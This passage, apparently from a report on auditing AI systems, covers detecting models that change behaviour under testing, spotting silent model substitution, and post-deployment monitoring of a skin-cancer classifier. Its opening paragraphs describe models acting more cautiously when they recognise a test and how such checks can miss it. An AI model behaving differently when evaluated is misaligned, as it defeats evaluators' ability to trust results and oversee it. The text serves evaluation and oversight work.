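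A flag is only a reason to investigate. If 5 of 100 models behaved this way, the check would catch about four and also flag nine or ten that didn't. The models in the experiment followed a simple instruction, whereas a model trying to avoid detection might produce a more natural pattern.

Uniform caution is harder to detect, because a model that is more careful with every request during a test looks like a model that is always careful. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues detect it by comparing the model's score on a 40-item test with its earlier score. This works if the model behaved normally the first time, but if it recognised both tests, the scores will agree and the check will find nothing.

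The researchers also compare a service's answers with answers previously collected from the model it claims to offer. The comparison can reveal that a provider has quietly substituted another model, but not whether the new model is better or worse. Detecting a substitution would help an evaluator whose verdict applies to only one version.

### Monitoring in use

Monitoring a system after purchase provides evidence from the hospital's own patients. Suppose a clinic uses the classifier on 2,000 patients a year, 200 of them with dark skin, and it is right about 160 of those 200. The 95% interval for its accuracy on dark skin runs from about 74% to 85%, which rules out the required 90%. The manufacturer's 60 images were not enough to show this. But by then the classifier has been wrong about 40 people, so where mistakes are dangerous, monitoring is a poor substitute for testing beforehand.

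Staff can help by reporting errors, since they see far more of the system's answers than any auditor. Schlicker and colleagues expect experience to make some users better at noticing and interpreting cues, while others become less attentive out of habit. Fewer reports could therefore mean that the system has improved or that staff have stopped checking it.

The clinic also finds out about some errors sooner than others. If the classifier raises a false alarm, a biopsy will usually show within weeks that the lesion was harmless. If it misses a melanoma, there may be no biopsy, and the patient may discover the cancer a year later at another hospital. A classifier that started to miss more melanomas would raise fewer alarms, and the clinic's records might at first show an improvement. To find missed melanomas sooner, the clinic could have a dermatologist re-examine a random sample of the patients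 the classifier had cleared.
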